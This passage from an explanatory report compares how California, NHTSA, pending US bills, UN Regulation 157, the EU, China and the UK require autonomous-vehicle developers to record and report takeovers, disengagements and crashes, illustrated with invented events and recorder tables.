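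The rules set no maximum number of failures or braking events. The DMV can refuse a permit if it decides the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk, and it considers the company's safety case along with the data. This avoids rewarding companies for a low count but makes decisions harder to predict. A robotaxi company needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).

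The DMV can also act after it issues a permit. Previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit, and the California State Assembly counts just two companies it acted against. That count evidently leaves out paperwork violations, since the DMV announced in 2024 that it was suspending a company for not filing its annual report.

Both cases followed crashes. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. The ADS shut down because its software mistook a tiny rounding difference for an error in the vehicle's position. The company lost its permit because the fault led to a crash and not only a disengagement. Two years later, a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after allegations that the company had paused its video of the crash before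 the dragging.

Short of suspension, the DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, restrict the roads, weather or hours in which it operates, or require a safety driver. It can impose restrictions immediately if the evidence points to an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish.

The DMV used this power against Waymo in November 2026. On November 5, three driverless Waymo vehicles entered a closed construction area on a Bay Area freeway, and the next day another encountered highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Walford (2026), in *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, reports that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all freeways in the state starting November 11, citing repeated incursions into construction zones. Waymo had already recalled and updated its software over similar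 incidents. The company said the recent construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

The new reports could easily miss this kind of failure. A driverless vehicle has no safety driver to take over, and one that drives through a construction zone without stopping is not immobilized. Companies don't have to report hard braking by commercial vehicles either. A police officer who saw the vehicle could issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. But the notice carries no set penalty, and an officer has to be there to issue it.

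Waymo's own logs may matter more in getting the restriction lifted. The company has to show the DMV that it has corrected the problem, and the most direct evidence would be a record of every construction zone its vehicles approached and what they did there.

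## What other authorities require

In the invented case earlier, a safety driver braked for a child who stepped into the road, and the van stopped without hitting anyone. A regulator could find out about such a takeover if the law requires the vehicle to record it, if the developer has to report it, or if regular totals include takeovers. A recording is useful only if someone later asks for it, and a total doesn't show what happened in each takeover.

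California would require a report if this takeover counts as a response to a system failure, which is unclear. Most other authorities would not, because they require reports only after a crash.

### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, collects crash reports under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. It applies to the companies NHTSA has served with it and covers both prototypes with a safety driver and commercial robotaxis. It also covers the more serious crashes of cars with Level 2 driver assistance.

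A company must report an ADS crash within five calendar days of learning about it if any of these happened:

- Someone died or went to a hospital for treatment.
- A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- An airbag deployed.
- A vehicle had to be towed.

Companies must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, a company must report a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or hit another vehicle or object. NHTSA chose these limits to exclude many crashes in which another driver bumps a stationary test vehicle.

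A crash requires a physical impact, but the test vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. Someone else's collision also counts if the test vehicle's braking or steering contributed to it, or if someone alleges it did. The company must report without waiting to verify the allegation.

The table shows how the order would apply to invented events. Nobody is hurt unless the table lists an injury, and every vehicle can drive away.

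| Event | Federal report |
|---|---|
| The safety driver brakes for a child and stops in time | none |
| A car bumps the van at a red light, causing $600 of damage | none |
| The ADS brakes for steam, and the car behind swerves into a lamp post, causing $5,000 of damage | by the 15th of the next month |
| The safety driver takes over and scrapes a parked car ten seconds later, causing $600 of damage | by the 15th of the next month |
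| The same scrape happens 40 seconds after the takeover | none |
| The van's mirror clips a cyclist, who gets a bruise | within five days |

Some commenters on the order wanted more types of reports. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA kept the order unchanged and declined to require reports of near misses, citing the extra work for companies. It already expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year from 67 companies.

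NHTSA's choice to base reporting on crashes is defensible for an agency looking for defects, since crash damage is easier to establish than whether a takeover was necessary. But a serious fault can stay out of the federal data if a skilled safety driver prevents the crash. NHTSA can still investigate incidents without a crash if it learns of them from a complaint or a news report, and can then ask for the logs.

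NHTSA also declined to collect mileage, so crash rates can't be calculated from these reports alone. It explained that the order is an early warning system and not a way to compare companies.

The public can download the reports from NHTSA's website, which the agency updates monthly. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the written narrative, where a company would normally explain that the safety driver had taken over. A company has to mark the words it considers confidential, and NHTSA can reject the claim.

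Some entries in the public data also list the wrong type of automation. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the errors.

### When the system switches off before impact

The order covers a crash if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over, so a developer must still report a crash if its software disengages at the last moment. The Uber system in Tempe disengaged 0.02 seconds before impact, and Pony.ai's shut down within 2.5 seconds of hitting a road divider, both well within the 30-second window.

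Failed attempts to switch on the automation also count. If a safety driver presses "Engage", the ADS does not engage, and the vehicle hits a post five seconds later, the company has to report the crash even though the automation was never on. This covers moments when a person may wrongly believe that the automation has taken over.

NHTSA justifies the 30-second window by citing the time a handover takes, possible confusion over who is driving, and the need to keep new reports comparable with old ones. At 65 miles per hour, a vehicle covers more than half a mile in that time, so some reported crashes will have little to do with the ADS. The window is still reasonable because investigators can set those reports aside, whereas a shorter window could leave relevant crashes unreported.

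Even with this window, the federal data include a takeover only if a crash follows. Before the Tempe crash, another Uber safety driver had steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. The company would have to report that crash today, but the same takeover would not appear in the federal data if the parking space had been empty.

### Rules and bills in progress

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and will reconsider what companies must report when it does. It is also working on a rule about how automated vehicles should behave on the road. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency will first ask for comments on the "behavioral competencies" a vehicle needs and on tests to measure them. It wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The plan includes finding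 metrics that predict safety, but NHTSA has not committed to using takeovers as one of them.

Congress has two bills that deal directly with safety data, and neither would require companies to report takeovers in general.

The *AV Safety Data Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would add monthly reports on mileage, injuries and "unplanned stoppage events". Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the Senate version in January, six months after Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the bill in the House. Companies would have to break down their miles by software version, county, road type and other categories, which would solve much of the problem of comparing a company that tests downtown with one that tests on highways. NHTSA would have to publish everything it receives as datasets.

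Under this bill, stoppages include cases where a vehicle stops in a travel lane and can't continue without "manual intervention". If a test van gets stuck halfway through a left turn and the safety driver has to finish it, the company would probably have to report the location, the cause and the delay in seconds. It would not have to report the takeover for the child, since the van was still moving, so the public would learn more about blocked lanes than about takeovers that protected pedestrians.

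U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in February, would replace the General Order for vehicles with an ADS. It would create a national crash database and require quarterly totals of automated miles, so that people could at least calculate crash rates. In other ways it asks for less than the current order:

| | General Order | SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with only minor damage | some | none |
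| Deadline for a serious crash | 5 days after notice | 30 days after the crash or 10 days after notice, whichever is later |
| Mileage | none | quarterly, for five years |
| Takeovers without a crash | none | none |

The bill would also stop states from requiring their own reports on the crashes it covers, unless the state's rule is identical. That wording doesn't mention takeovers or system failures, so California's requirement to report system failures might remain in force. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that a House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, one of its original sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it. The bill's deadline for the new database, September 30, 2026, has passed.

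The BUILD America 250 Act, a much larger transportation bill, also covers automated trucks. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the bill's section on automated commercial vehicles as a sign of bipartisan progress. The bill left committee in May but is not law. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that the committee's likely next chair does not want to start over. Any of these bills not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

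### States that ask for little

Arizona, where the Tempe crash happened, doesn't require developers to report disengagements. Texas doesn't require regular takeover reports either, though it requires automated vehicles to have a recording device and companies to get state authorization before running driverless vehicles commercially. Aurora's figures for trips between Dallas and Houston come from its letters to shareholders.

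Such states depend heavily on the federal reports. The Texas and Virginia transportation departments were among those that raised concerns about the reports' public availability, confidentiality or accuracy. NHTSA replied that it can't give confidential business information to state governments. A state official who wants to know whether a safety driver took over before a crash may therefore find the relevant sentence blacked out and have to ask the company.

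### Crash recorders and ADS data loggers

Many laws require a recorder in the vehicle, but "recorder" can refer to different devices. Most new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and seat belt data around a crash. A common trigger is a change in speed of 8 kilometers per hour within 150 milliseconds.

Ordinary driving can't produce that. Braking at 7 meters per second squared, close to the limit on dry pavement, changes a car's speed by less than 4 kilometers per hour in 150 milliseconds. An EDR with this trigger would save no data, however hard the safety driver brakes for the child.

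It might save nothing even if the van hit the child. A two-ton vehicle that hits an 80-kilogram adult loses less than 4% of its speed in the impact. At 40 miles per hour (64 kilometers per hour), that is about 2.5 kilometers per hour, well below the trigger. Some vehicles have additional triggers for pedestrian collisions, such as the activation of a pop-up hood.

The European rules for cars and vans, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle identification number, location, date, time, and information about the driver from EDR data. This protects privacy, but an investigator needs other evidence to match the data with a flag or a video.

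SAE International's J3197, a recommended practice published in 2020 and revised in 2021, describes a data logger for vehicles with an automated driving system. The logger supplements the event data recorder and is meant to show what the automation was doing before a collision, which matters most when nobody was in the driver's seat to describe it. J3197 sets a minimum list of data to record and a common format, so that investigators don't need a different method for each manufacturer.

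In Tempe, for example, speed and steering data alone would not have shown that the software had detected the woman several seconds before the crash.

J3197 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it is meant for analyzing collisions. A developer that wants to keep recordings of takeovers should make disengagements a trigger too.

### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that is much closer to a takeover log. The regulation, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for highways. Its recorder is called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It must make an entry when:

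- the system switches on
- the system switches off, with separate reasons for the off button, steering, braking and accelerating
- the system asks the driver to take over, because of a failure, for example, or because a planned stretch of automated driving is ending
- an emergency maneuver starts or ends
- the system begins a minimal risk maneuver, normally because the driver hasn't responded
- the vehicle detects a collision or a severe failure

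Each entry has the type of event, the reason if there is one, the date, and the time to the second. The software version must also be identifiable. These entries are more precise than Dataspeed's log, which doesn't distinguish the brake from the accelerator.

The timestamps may be off by up to a second either way, and a car at 130 kilometers per hour travels 36 meters in one second. If a takeover request and the driver's braking fall within the same second, the recorder must still show which came first. An investigator could then tell that the driver braked after the request, but not whether the reaction took 0.2 seconds or 0.9.

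Suppose a car cuts in on a highway and the driver brakes just in time. The DSSAD would record that the driver ended automated driving by braking at, say, 2:32:07 p.m. It doesn't have to record the other car, the distance between them or the location, so the entry can't show that the takeover prevented a crash. The entry stays in the vehicle, and national law determines who can read it.

In May 2026, delegates received a proposal to replace "override" with "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The difference matters when counting takeovers because an override doesn't always switch the automation off.

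Regulation 157 applies to vehicles that manufacturers want approved for sale. Prototypes with a safety driver normally run under national or local test rules, so a country with strict recorder requirements for vehicles on sale can have loose ones for road tests.

### The newer UN rules

The UN has also been preparing rules that would cover automated driving systems in general, not just lane keeping. The recorder provisions began as separate guidance, which the vehicle forum endorsed in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The drafters then moved the guidance into annexes of two parallel texts. One is a UN regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify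 their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group working on the recorder had two items left to settle before the June 2026 meetings.

The purpose of the recorder has broadened. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, wrote that it was meant to help establish the cause of a crash and the status of the system and the driver. The working group later told delegates that the main aim was to monitor overall safety performance and identify when the ADS was in control. GlobalAutoRegs notes that courts and insurers could use the data, but that liability was not the primary goal.

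That change is a reason to record other events as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists timestamped entries for switching an automated feature on or off, leaving the ODD, and responding with a fallback. The recorder also saves continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensor measurements around a trigger such as a collision. For the takeover that saved the child, this recorder would log a deactivation. It would save the continuous data only if the hard braking or the takeover were a trigger.

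The new rules are also meant to keep manufacturers reporting after approval. Under this in-service reporting, manufacturers monitor their vehicles on the road, tell the authorities about serious safety problems, and send periodic summaries. A regulator can then learn about a near miss without reading the data from every recorder, but only if the manufacturer finds the event and considers it relevant to safety. California's old reports were hard to compare because manufacturers had the same discretion.

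### The European Union

The EU relies on Regulation 157 for automated vehicles that still need a driver, as the recitals on EUR-Lex explain. It has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. These rules require the vehicles to have a recorder and manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences once the vehicles are in service.

These occurrences can include events without a crash, so the EU requires more reporting than the US General Order in this respect. But the reports go to approval authorities, and the EU has no public list of them comparable to NHTSA's monthly data. Fully automated vehicles have no safety driver, so the nearest equivalent to the van's takeover would be a remote operator stepping in or the vehicle performing an emergency maneuver by itself.

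Each EU member state decides what information it requires about prototypes on its roads. A developer testing the same van in two member states could therefore have different duties for the same kind of takeover.

### China

China has a mandatory national standard for automated-driving recorders, GB 44497-2024, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Like Regulation 157, it requires recorders to log events such as switching the automation on or off and asking the driver to take over, along with more detailed data around collisions. The vehicle therefore stores a record of takeovers, but the standard doesn't require reporting them to the government.

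Separate national rules from 2021 govern road tests, and cities apply them and can add to them. Test vehicles must keep data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident or an automation failure, including who or what was in control. NVIDIA's black-box mode keeps a third as much history. Companies also send the local authorities a progress report every six months.

As under California's new rules, the takeover for the child would count only if "failure" includes bad driving by software that reports no fault.

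Public takeover figures from China are scarce. Beijing has published annual reports on its road tests, which feature mileage most prominently. The robotaxi disengagements from Beijing and Guangzhou that Zhou and colleagues analyzed became public through a research paper.

### The United Kingdom

The British government's code of practice for automated vehicle trials is guidance, not law. Under the code, a trial vehicle should have a recorder that can show whether it was in manual or automated mode, and the organization running the trial should give investigators the data after an incident. The organization should also publish a version of its safety case, so that residents can read in advance why it thinks the trial is safe. The code doesn't provide for a public count of takeovers.

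In 2021, the national standards body, BSI, published PAS 1882, a companion specification on collecting and managing trial data for incident investigations. It helps a trial team decide before the first drive what to record and how to preserve it. Like J3197, it is binding only if a law, contract or permit requires it. The trial team would probably log the van's takeover, but nobody would have to send that record to the government unless the takeover led to an investigation.

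Britain is also helping to write the UN's new recorder rules. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes technical advice to the government on which data the recorder should store to monitor safety and investigate incidents. Those choices will matter more for vehicles on sale than for trials.

### The requirements side by side

The table leaves out California and the bills before Congress. "Stays in vehicle" means the rule sets no deadline for sending the recorded data to anyone.

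| Requirement | Trigger | Required data | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US General Order, serious crashes | death, hospital treatment, vulnerable road user hit, airbag or tow | crash form with narrative | 5 days after notice | yes, with redactions |
| US General Order, other ADS crashes | certain property damage | same form | 15th of next month | yes, with redactions |
| UN Regulation 157 | system on or off, takeover request, emergency maneuver, collision, severe failure | event, reason, date, time to the second, software version | stays in vehicle | no |
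| UN guidance for newer ADS recorders | feature on or off, ODD exit, fallback, collision | timestamped events, plus motion and sensor data around collisions | stays in vehicle | no |
| EU, fully automated vehicles in service | safety-relevant occurrences | report to the authorities | depends on severity, plus periodic reports | not routinely |
| China, GB 44497-2024 | system on or off, takeover request, collision | timestamped events, more detail around collisions | stays in vehicle | no |
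| China, road tests | accident or failure | at least the preceding 90 seconds | stored by the company, with progress reports every six months | some city totals |
| UK trial guidance | incident | driving mode and other vehicle data | when investigators ask | safety case summary only |
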